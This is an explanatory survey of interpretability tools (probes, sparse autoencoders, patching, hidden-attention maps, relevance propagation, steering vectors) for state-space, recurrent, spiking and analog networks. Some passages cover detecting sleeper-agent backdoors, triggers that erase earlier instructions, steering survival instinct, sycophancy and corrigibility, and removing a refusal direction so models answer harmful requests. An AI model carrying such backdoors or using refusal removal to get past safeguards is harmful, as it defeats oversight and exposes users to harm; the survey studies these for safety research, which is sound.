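# Interpretability tools for spiking, recurrent, state-space and analog neural networks

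## The tools, the architectures, and what each tool needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs, through the numbers it computes along the way. Ordinary testing compares only inputs and outputs, so it can miss problems inside the network. For example, a model might behave well on every test question and still have a backdoor that a particular phrase triggers. Much of the interest in mechanistic interpretability comes from people who worry about cases like this.

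Nearly all current interpretability methods were developed on transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists applying these methods to other designs as an open problem. The problem is more pressing than a few years ago because several of the largest open-weight models of 2026 are no longer pure transformers.

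### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The network's weights stay fixed after training. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and almost every interpretability method uses them as its data.

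Each layer of a transformer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each token position separately. Attn is attention, which moves information between positions. Since every step is an addition, the vector after the last layer equals the original token vector plus the sum of the layers' contributions, so a researcher can ask how much of the final answer came from, for example, the MLP in layer 12. Real models also rescale the vector before each layer, but this complicates the sum only slightly, because for a fixed input the rescaling amounts to multiplying by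 a number.

At each position, an attention head computes three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including the current one, uses the softmax function to turn these scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head at the position of "are" might put most of its weight on "keys", and so bring forward the information that the subject is plural. The model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

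### Features and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally: that the text is in French, or that the current word sits inside a quotation. The obvious place to look for features is in single neurons, and early researchers did find some neurons with a clear meaning. But many neurons respond to several things that have nothing to do with each other. So researchers now usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, which may cut across many neurons. On this picture an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum,

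$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. If the picture is right, projecting $h$ onto $\phi_i$ measures the feature, and adding more of $\phi_i$ while the model runs should push the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. A vector used like this is a *steering vector*.

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than their activation vectors have dimensions. A 2,560-dimensional space can hold only 2,560 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Features represented along almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few of them are active at once.

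The evidence for all this is good but partial. Simple linear methods work on many models and concepts, which would be hard to explain if features were never directions. But researchers have also found features with curved or multi-dimensional shapes, and neurons can respond to several features even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Barez and colleagues treat linear features as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems fair, and it matters here because most of those settings were transformers.

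### Probes, sparse autoencoders, patching and tracing

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations without changing the network. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input by whether it has some property, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the property is present. Probes take little compute to train and can work surprisingly well. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They took the difference between average activations on two sets of short prompts, one where the assistant answers "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous and one where it answers "no". Projection onto that one direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, where guessing would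 give 50%, although the short prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information, and a flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for memorisation by training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones.

Where a probe needs someone to name the property in advance, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) produces a list of candidate features without labels. It is a second, smaller network that takes in an activation vector $h$, computes a long list of coefficients $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}})$, and rebuilds the original as $\hat{h} = W_{\text{out}} z$. Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the dictionary, and each column is an *atom*. There are several times more atoms than dimensions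 in $h$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few atoms explain any one activation. The sum is used in place of a count of the nonzero coefficients because a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The SAE could reduce this sum without any gain in sparsity by making $z$ tiny and the atoms huge, so researchers usually hold every atom to length one. After training, a person or a language model labels each atom by looking at the texts on which it is active. Known problems are that a general atom can fail to activate on cases that a more specific atom has absorbed, and that two training runs can give different dictionaries. Good reconstruction of the activations also doesn't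 show that the SAE has found the steps of the model's own computation.

*Activation patching* tests cause and effect. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher also runs it on "The capital of Italy is", records an activation from somewhere in the middle, and then repeats the French run with that activation pasted in. If the answer moves towards "Rome", the output depends on what that activation carries. More formally, for a set of components $S$ and some score $M$ of the output, such as the gap between the scores of two answers, the effect is

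$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where the second run has the replacement activations $\tilde{h}_S$ in place of the originals. By repeating this over many components and the connections between them, a researcher can pick out a *circuit*, the part of the network that carries out one task. Circuit analysis actually began in convolutional networks, which process images, before researchers took it to language models. The circuits people find are rarely complete: Barez and colleagues put the typical share of behavioural variance that a circuit explains at 60–80%. A null result is also weak evidence, because a network may have a backup route.

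*Circuit tracing* builds a graph of which features influenced which others as the model produced its output for a single prompt. It uses a simplified replacement for the model, in which those influences become linear once the researcher fixes quantities such as the attention weights at their values for that prompt.

### Other ways to carry information through time

A transformer remembers the past by storing the keys and values of every token. The older approach is to store a fixed-size summary and update it. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the general form as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the *recurrent state*, the memory the network carries from one step to the next. In a classic recurrent neural network, $f$ is nonlinear. Typically, the network multiplies the old state and the new input by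 weight matrices, adds the results and applies a squashing function such as tanh to the sum. Because of this nonlinearity, the network must compute the first 499 steps before it can compute step 500, so training is slow on hardware that gets its speed from doing many things at once. Gradient-based training also has trouble linking distant events, which reduced interest in these networks in the 1990s.

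A network with full recurrence can use a conclusion from one step at the next without needing a higher layer. In a transformer, a conclusion that depends on one from the previous token has to be computed in a higher layer, and eventually the layers run out. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes his fishing pole to "the bank". A transformer can identify this as a river bank in its deep layers, but the shallow layers can't use that result at later tokens, so the model can still answer that the man will probably find a cash machine there.

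A *state-space model* (SSM) keeps the fixed-size memory and makes the update linear:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

(The letter $h$ is standard here too, but it now means the recurrent state.) $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, and numbers that do this are called *gates*. $B_t x_t$ is the *write*, the amount that the current token adds. $C_t$ turns the state into the layer's output. If the state is a single number, with $A = 0.5$, $B = 1$ and inputs 1, 0, 2, it goes 1, then 0.5, then 2.25. In older state-space models, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same at every step. Mamba, the best-known recent family, computes them from the current token, so the layer can keep its memory through filler words and clear it when something new begins. A Mamba layer is therefore not linear in its input. But once the gate values are fixed for a given text, everything else about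 the memory is linear, and several interpretability methods rely on this.

In current models the state is a matrix. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SINKSTATE*, give the update in Mamba-2 as

$$H_t = \alpha_t H_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t q_t,$$

with a gate $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 and with the same cast of queries, keys and values as in attention. Many authors therefore file these layers under "linear attention". Gated DeltaNet, a widely used relative, adds a correction called the delta rule: before storing a value under a key, the layer looks up what the state already returns for that key, and it writes only the difference. Leaving out Gated DeltaNet's extra gate, the update is

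$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1} k_t) k_t^\top ,$$

where $S_t$ is the state and $\beta_t$ sets the size of the correction. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSDN*, describe this as one step of gradient descent on the retrieval error. The point of such refinements is to repair a known weakness. A fixed-size memory has to hold a text of any length, and models of this kind do worse than transformers at exact recall of something from earlier in the prompt.

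A fixed-size state can still be large. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, has 21 Mamba-2 layers with 96 heads each, and every head holds a state of 80 by 128 numbers, for a total of about 20 million. By comparison, the residual stream of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model has 2,560 numbers at each token. Much of the state may be redundant, though. In three models that Jiang and colleagues measured, between 2 and 15 components, out of up to 128, accounted for 99% of a state.

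*Hybrid models* stack many recurrent layers with an occasional full attention layer between them, which restores much of the lost recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the recurrent layers build the query that attention then uses to find the right token.

*Spiking neural networks* are modeled more closely on biology. Each unit builds up a voltage over time and sends an all-or-nothing pulse when the voltage crosses a threshold. Between pulses the unit sends nothing, so hardware designed for spiking networks can save energy. The voltages hold the network's memory, and both the timing and the rate of a unit's pulses can carry information.

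*Analog hardware* represents values by physical quantities, such as voltages and currents, rather than the binary digits of an ordinary computer (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*). For neural networks, the most common form is analog in-memory computing. The chip stores each weight as, for instance, the conductance of a tiny device. A voltage across the device produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the chip performs a matrix multiplication where the weights are stored. Time plays the same role as in the network the chip runs.

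### A change of algorithm or a change of substrate

Recurrent, state-space and spiking networks use different algorithms from transformers, while analog in-memory computing is a different physical substrate. A transformer on an analog chip has the same layers, residual stream and attention heads, with some noise in the arithmetic.

Engineers already mix architectures and hardware. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a small transformer, on a 14-nanometre analog chip. *Selective KV Cache Protection* (2026) covers running transformer language models on analog hardware and cites work that runs state-space models on it. Conversely, most researchers train and study spiking models as software on ordinary digital processors.

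The distinction is less clear for one kind of analog machine, the general-purpose analog computers that Ulmann and colleagues describe. Their wiring is the program, and they have no stored instructions. To solve $\dot{x} = -\lambda x$, a digital program might step forward a hundredth of a second at a time, while the analog machine connects an integrator's output back to its own input and lets the voltage follow the equation. A network built this way would have only signals in continuous time, with no layers to step through and no discrete tokens. If the results have to survive small disturbances, such machines can compute exactly what a digital computer can. The difference for an interpretability researcher is access, and the machines' HALT mode helps with this by freezing the integrators so that an operator can read out their values.

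### Where the architectures stand in late 2026

Models at the largest scale now use state-space and related layers in hybrids with attention. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, an article on the February 2026 release of Alibaba's model family, calls the hybrid design the release's big architectural bet. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Its 60 layers repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, according to Qwen's model card. The 4-billion-parameter version repeats the same pattern over 32 layers, according to its own card.

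In August the company released the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, counts 69 Gated DeltaNet layers and 23 attention layers in it. The report gives nearly the same split, 69 and 24, for Kimi K3, a rival model whose weights were released two weeks earlier. Jiang and colleagues name both among the leading hybrids, along with Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.3-Flash, and say that these models match full-attention baselines while using fewer computing resources. Studying only the attention layers of such a model therefore leaves out about three quarters of its layers.

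No release of this size uses classic nonlinear recurrence. Mozer and colleagues argue that researchers should bring back richer recurrence, mostly by building it into transformers or improving state-space models.

Spiking language models are much smaller. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained spiking versions of RWKV, a recurrent language model, with 58 million to about 1 billion parameters, and one with 2.44 billion. For comparison, they also trained non-spiking RWKV models and ordinary transformers. The spiking models' loss was 0.51 nats higher than the transformers' at the smallest training budget and 0.39 nats higher at the largest budget in the comparison. A gap of 0.39 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about a third less probability on average. About 0.16 of the gap comes from RWKV itself and does not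 shrink. The part due to spiking fell from 0.34 to 0.23, but Saunders and colleagues used far less compute than serious language models do and cannot say whether the trend continues. Other groups convert pretrained language models into spiking ones, and *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) presents brain-inspired foundation models for long texts.

Analog chips are further behind in capacity, though companies have started to promote them. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that TetraMem has just sent a design to the factory that holds up to 64 million 4-bit parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, describes an accelerator on a small plug-in card that targets 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts. Research hardware is denser. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a building block with 4.8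 million weights per square millimetre, but at that density 4 billion weights would still take up more than 800 square millimetres.

### Four requirements

How well a tool transfers to another architecture depends on what it requires. The most basic requirement is activations that a researcher can read. Any network that runs as software, including a spiking one, meets it in principle. For example, TransformerLens, a library for recording and editing activations, includes an adapter for Qwen3.5 (*transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module*). In practice, recurrent states can be harder to read because fast implementations process tokens in chunks and pass the state along only at chunk boundaries. A researcher who wants the state after every token may have to run a slower version. On a physical analog chip, a researcher has to measure a value to read it.

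Some tools also need a space in which features add linearly. The residual stream is the standard candidate, and most modern state-space models have one. Recurrent states are less obvious candidates, as are spike trains, in which each spike is all-or-nothing. Even the residual stream can vary between models. Kimi K3 departs from the plain running sum by letting a layer recombine the outputs of many earlier layers, while Qwen3.5's public code keeps the sum.

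Patching needs runs that a researcher can repeat and edit. The same input should give the same activations, so that any change in the output comes from the edit. Noise on an analog chip makes activations vary between runs, so the effect of the edit is harder to isolate. Runs of a recurrent network repeat well enough, but an edit at one step alters every later state, so researchers have to be careful when they say what the edit tested. Many large transformers have a similar problem because they send each token through a few "expert" MLPs out of hundreds, and a patch in one layer can change which experts the later layers select.

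Circuit tracing has the strictest requirement, because it needs a computation that becomes linear around one input. In a transformer, researchers freeze the attention weights, and in a state-space layer the gates are the natural thing to freeze. A classic recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step, so a linear account of it is an approximation that can become less accurate over a long text. Spiking units are harder still to linearize, because a threshold has no useful slope. People who train spiking networks replace the threshold's jump with a smooth curve when they compute gradients, but it is not clear that an explanation based on that curve would describe the actual network.

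| Tool | Activations a researcher can read | Features that add linearly | Runs that repeat and accept edits | Computation that is linear around one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, with labels | In part: a single direction must separate the classes | No | No |
| Steering vector | Yes, to find the vector | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, in very large numbers | Yes | Only to check that an atom affects the output | No |
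| Activation patching | Yes, from both runs | No | Yes | No |
| Circuit tracing | Yes, across all layers | Yes | Yes, to check the graph against the model | Yes |

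## Reading a state-space layer as a form of attention

In a transformer, the attention weights show which earlier tokens a head drew on. A state-space layer has no such weights to inspect, because it blends everything it reads into one recurrent state. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) use a few lines of algebra to recover a table of weights from the layer.

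### Unrolling the recurrence

In the state-space equations $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and $y_t = C_t h_t$, a state that starts empty becomes $B_1 x_1$ after one token. At the second token the gate scales this and the layer adds a new write, which gives $A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2$. After the third it is $A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3$, and in general

$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \tilde\alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{t,j} = C_t \,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\, B_j .$$

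So the output at step $t$ is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weight on input $j$ depends on how the layer wrote that input into its state ($B_j$), how much of it the gates have kept since then (the product of the $A$s), and how the layer reads its state at step $t$ ($C_t$).

Suppose the state is a single number, $B$ and $C$ are always 1, and the gates are 0.5 at step 2 and 0.8 at step 3. The weights are then

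$$\tilde\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row of the matrix holds the third output's weights on the three inputs, which are 0.4, 0.8 and 1. If the last gate drops to 0.1, these weights become 0.05, 0.1 and 1, and the first two tokens have little effect on the third output.

This matrix works like an attention matrix, with some differences. Because there is no softmax, its rows need not sum to one and its weights can be negative. The weight between two positions also depends, through the gates, on every token in between, whereas the score in ordinary attention depends only on the query at one position and the key at the other.

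Ali and colleagues use a counting task to argue that the gates let a state-space layer do something an attention head can't. The input is a string of bits, and the output at each position is the number of consecutive 1s ending there. A gate equal to the current bit solves the task: $h_t = x_t h_{t-1} + x_t$ turns 1, 1, 0, 1 into 1, 2, 0, 1. They prove that a single attention head with one-number queries, keys and values can't do this. But their proof assumes the head has no information about position, so the head can't distinguish 0, 1, 1 from 1, 0, 1. Real transformers have that information, so the result doesn't show much about them.

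### From thousands of matrices to one map

The original Mamba runs a separate recurrence for each channel (each number in the layer's internal vector) and gives each channel a state of $N$ numbers. These $N$ numbers never mix, so each produces its own attention matrix. A layer with $D$ channels has $D \times N$ matrices, while an attention layer has one per head. Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small image classifier, has 384 channels per layer, and DeiT-Tiny, a comparable transformer, has 3 heads. With $N = 16$, a common choice, each Vision-Mamba-Tiny layer has 6,144 matrices, compared with 3 in DeiT-Tiny. The 6,144 matrices are not fully independent, because all the channels in a layer share the same $C$ and differ only in their gates and in the scale of their writes.

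Ali and colleagues adapted a transformer method called attention rollout to produce a relevance map that a person can inspect. They average the attention matrices over the channels of each layer, add the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiply the results across layers. An image classifier of this kind predicts the class from one special token, so that token's row in the final product gives a relevance score for each patch of the image. A variant called Mamba-Attribution also uses the gradient of a chosen class's score, which makes the map specific to that class.

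Ali and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet photographs by blacking out pixels, the most relevant first, and tracking accuracy. A good map makes accuracy fall quickly, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. The area was 18.8 for rollout on Mamba and 20.6 for rollout on a transformer. When they blacked out the least relevant pixels first, where a higher number is better, the transformer scored 43.5 and Mamba 41.9. They point out that the Mamba model may be more sensitive to black patches, which would lower both of its numbers.

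They also compared the maps with outlines of the object in each picture. With rollout, the overlap was 51.5% on Mamba and 47.9% on the transformer, but with the class-specific methods it was 54.2% and 60.6%. On science questions, maps for a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba language model scored about the same as maps for a similar transformer. Overall, the hidden matrices seem roughly as useful as real attention matrices.

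### When the equivalence is exact

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, looked at the case where the gate at each step is a single number $a_t$ that scales the whole state. It then comes out of the product as an ordinary factor, and the weight is $(a_t \cdots a_{j+1})(C_t \cdot B_j)$. For the whole sequence,

$$Y = \left(L \circ C B^\top\right) X, \qquad L_{t,j} = a_t \cdots a_{j+1} \ \text{ for } j \le t,$$

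where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and $L$ is zero above the diagonal. $C$ plays the part of the queries, $B$ the keys and $X$ the values. This is exactly attention without the softmax, except that the usual mask of ones and zeros has become a mask that fades with each gate.

Dao and Gu call this state-space duality, and they used it mainly to speed up computation. The recurrence needs fewer operations on long texts, while the matrix form suits graphics processors. Their algorithm uses the matrix form inside short chunks of text and the recurrence between chunks. The resulting model, Mamba-2, has a core layer that runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's. Mamba-2 also helps with interpretability, because all the channels in a head share one matrix, so there are far fewer matrices to examine.

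The title of their paper slightly overstates the connection, which a footnote limits to certain kinds of attention. Softmax attention is not covered because it takes the exponential of each score, and writing $\exp(q \cdot k)$ as a dot product of transformed queries and keys would take infinitely many dimensions, more than any fixed-size state can hold.

Dao and Gu also prove that any block of the matrix on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$. Suppose a head copies a 50-token string by making each output attend only to its source token. Those weights form a 50-by-50 identity matrix, which has rank 50, so one head can't produce it exactly unless $N$ is at least 50. This rank limit, which softmax attention doesn't have, is one way to see why fixed-size memories are weaker at exact recall.

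The same unrolling works for the delta rule, which matters because the largest hybrid models use Gated DeltaNet. Leaving out its extra gate again, the weight on the value $v_j$ in the output at step $t$ is

$$\beta_j\, k_j^\top (I - \beta_{j+1} k_{j+1} k_{j+1}^\top) \cdots (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, q_t .$$

If a later token writes to the same unit-length key with $\beta = 1$, this weight falls to zero, because the layer has overwritten the old value.

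*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives settings under which a linear recurrent network with multiplicative gates computes linear attention exactly, and reports that networks of this type learn these settings in training. Trained LSTMs and GRUs, the classic gated networks with nonlinear memory, did not learn them.

### Putting the rest of the block back

The hidden matrix describes only the recurrence, which is one part of a Mamba block. A short convolution first mixes each token with the few tokens before it, and a nonlinear function called SiLU, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, transforms the result. After the recurrence, the block multiplies the output by an output gate, another set of numbers that depend on the input. A large weight on one token may therefore reflect information from the token before it, and the output gate may discard information from the recurrence.

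Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added the missing parts as matrices. The convolution is already linear, so it can be written as a matrix. For a given text, the sigmoid inside SiLU and the output gate are each a list of numbers, which can be written as a diagonal matrix. Multiplying all the matrices together gives one corrected attention matrix per channel. The overlap with object outlines rose from 54.2% to 62.5%, above the transformer's 60.6%.

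They then removed the parts one at a time:

| Parts in the matrix | Overlap with object outlines |
|---|---|
| All parts | 62.5% |
| Without SiLU | 62.4% |
| Without the output gate | 55.8% |
| Without the convolution | 50.6% |
| Recurrence only | 53.2% |

A matrix that left out only the convolution did worse than one built from the recurrence alone, so including more of the layer's components can make the matrix worse. Zimerman and colleagues also derived matrices of this kind for RWKV and for Griffin, another recurrent language model.

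Even a complete matrix gives only each token's weight, while its contribution to the output also depends on its input. In the three-token example, if the inputs are 10, 0 and 1, the third output is 4 + 0 + 1. Four fifths of it comes from the first token, although the third has the largest weight. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, therefore compute the vector that each token contributes to each output and use measures such as its length as the score. SiLU prevents an exact decomposition, because its input from the convolution is a sum over several tokens, and SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. They instead apply SiLU to each token's part separately, an approximation whose error grows from 0.21 per layer in the first third of a 48-layer model to 0.57 in the last third.

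Alternatively, one can remove this SiLU and train the model further, which makes the decomposition exact and the model easier to analyse. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, this barely changed translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard score), though the result covers only this one small model size.

To test the maps, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy a 50-token string, where a good map should show a clear diagonal line. On Mamba-2, the maps had an average precision of 0.86, against 0.49 for the original hidden attention. They also compared maps from a small Mamba-1 trained for German-to-English translation with word alignments made by people. Using the best layer for each method, the error rate was 0.46, against 0.84 for hidden attention. They expect the method to extend to DeltaNet but did not try it.

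### Passing relevance back from the output

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's final score among the units of the last layer, then among those of the layer before, and so on back to the input tokens. The shares should add up to the same total at every layer.

The simplest version of layer-wise relevance propagation multiplies each input by its gradient. In Mamba, this fails to preserve total relevance in three places: SiLU, the recurrence and the output gate. At the output gate, for example, both numbers in the product depend on the same input, so the product behaves like $x^2$. Multiplying $x$ by the gradient of $x^2$ gives $2x^2$, which is twice the output. MambaLRP fixes this by treating half of the product's value as a constant, which halves the gradient. In SiLU it holds the sigmoid constant. In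 the recurrence it holds $A$, $B$ and $C$ constant, so relevance flows back along exactly the weights that Ali and colleagues derived.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored each method by how much faster the model's output falls when they delete the most relevant inputs first rather than the least relevant. On ImageNet, MambaLRP scored 4.7 and Mamba-Attribution 2.7. On movie reviews with a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, the scores were 1.25 and 0.63. MambaLRP's treatment of the recurrence mattered most. Without it, the ImageNet score fell to 0.14. MambaLRP can also expose bad reasons for a prediction, such as the classifier's reliance on a Chinese watermark in one photograph.

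Other groups' tests rank the methods differently. Ali and colleagues report that Mamba-Attribution matches object outlines better than the relevance-propagation method (54.2% versus 50.0%). On the copying task, Pitorro and Treviso measured an AUC of 0.40 for MambaLRP, which is below chance. But when they required one map for the whole model in the German-to-English test, MambaLRP had a lower alignment error than their own method (0.50 versus 0.68).

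Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Comparing a map with object outlines or word alignments tests whether it marks what a person would mark, but the model may be using something else, such as a watermark. Deletion tests are closer to what a safety researcher wants to know, although they use damaged inputs unlike the model's training data.

### Whether the weights explain the output

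Researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions well before Mamba. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied LSTMs with an attention layer. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was only about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could also change the weights drastically without changing the prediction. For one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction.

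Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights came from a separate search for each review and that no trained model had produced them. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. To test whether the learned weights were informative, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that reads each word in isolation. On movie reviews, it scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere. The learned weights therefore contain some information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter were convinced by the evidence that attention correlates only weakly with importance. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, looked only at tasks where the two do correlate, and still concluded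 from experiments with people that attention maps don't work as explanations.

The correlation is probably weak because an LSTM's vector at the word "waste" already contains information from the surrounding words, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on that word alone. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation on movie reviews rose to about 0.65. Mamba has the same problem as the LSTM, because every layer after the first receives vectors that earlier layers have mixed, and the convolution mixes tokens even in the first layer. Rollout accounts for some of this mixing by multiplying the layers' attention matrices together, but it averages over channels that may be doing different things.

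Holding the gates fixed also hides how tokens affect the gates. In the three-token example, the model computes the last gate from the third token. If that token lowers the gate from 0.8 to 0.1, the first token's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.05, while the third token's own weight stays at 1. The map shows that the first token lost its influence, but not that the third token caused the loss. Freezing attention weights in a transformer hides the same kind of effect.

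Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote out the missing term and dropped it because it breaks conservation, and their deletion scores improved substantially. That is a good reason to drop the term when ranking words in ordinary text, but a weaker one when looking for a backdoor, because a trigger phrase could work mainly by erasing earlier instructions from the model's state. To detect such a trigger, a researcher would have to change the suspect tokens, let the model recompute its gates, and see whether the output changes.

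## Probes, prediction lenses and steering vectors in Mamba and RWKV

Probes, prediction lenses and steering vectors operate on the residual stream. Mamba and RWKV both have one, so these tools need less work to adapt than attention maps, which required new formulas for Mamba. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried all three tools and found that they mostly work without changes. The researchers compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM-3b, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text, and RWKV-v5 7b with Llama-2-7b-chat.

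### Steering with contrasting answers

To make a steering vector, Paulo and colleagues used two-choice questions from earlier work on transformers. In one question, the developers want the model to use more slang and ask whether it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. Each question appears twice, once with the letter that shows the behaviour under study and once with the other letter. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations at the answer letter,

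$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z],$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream and $z$ means that the answer shows the behaviour. They then added a multiple of $v_\ell$, usually between −3 and 3, while the model answered questions. The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preference for short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

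Steering worked best in the middle layers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (hallucination). Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model. Among the larger models, RWKV responded less than Llama on some behaviours, but its responses were more consistent across layers. These differences in effect size don't mean much, because Paulo and colleagues did not scale the vectors to a common length, so a multiplier of 3 may steer one model more strongly than another.

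The weak result on refusal may depend on where in the model the steering vector was estimated. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) computed the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts in several models, including Falcon-Mamba-7B. The resulting direction controlled refusals when they estimated it from a layer's output, before the layer adds that output to the residual stream, but made the text degenerate when they estimated it from the residual stream. In a control on a transformer, the effect depended on where they estimated the direction, and where they added it made no clear difference.

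In Falcon-Mamba, adding the direction whenever a probe flagged a prompt as harmful reduced the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98% to 5%. This is evidence that the direction affects refusal, but as a defence it works only as well as returning a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt. Removing the direction made models answer more of the harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

### Steering the recurrent state

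Paulo and colleagues also tried *state steering*, which applies the same subtraction to the recurrent state. In one demonstration, they subtracted the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French" and added half the difference to RWKV's state just before the model began a story about dogs, which it then wrote in French. With ordinary steering, by contrast, they added the vector at every generated token.

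One edit can be enough because the layer carries its state forward, and the gates determine how fast the edit fades. If every gate is 0.99, 37% of the edit remains after 100 tokens.

State steering changed the behaviours in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with ordinary steering usually had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but less than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary steering already changes the state. The layer computes each write to the state from the residual stream, so adding a vector to the stream also changes every write. The two edits would then partly duplicate each other. Paulo and colleagues did not test this explanation. Measuring how far ordinary steering moves the state in the direction of the state vector would test it.

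Another option is to change how much the model writes to its recurrent state. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method intended to reduce sycophancy in models with Gated DeltaNet layers. The method lowers the write gate $\beta_t$ on prompt tokens that apply pressure and raises it on tokens that carry evidence.

### Amplifying a suspected bottleneck

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use "steering" differently in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They multiply some of a layer's activations by a constant, aiming to improve the model's general performance.

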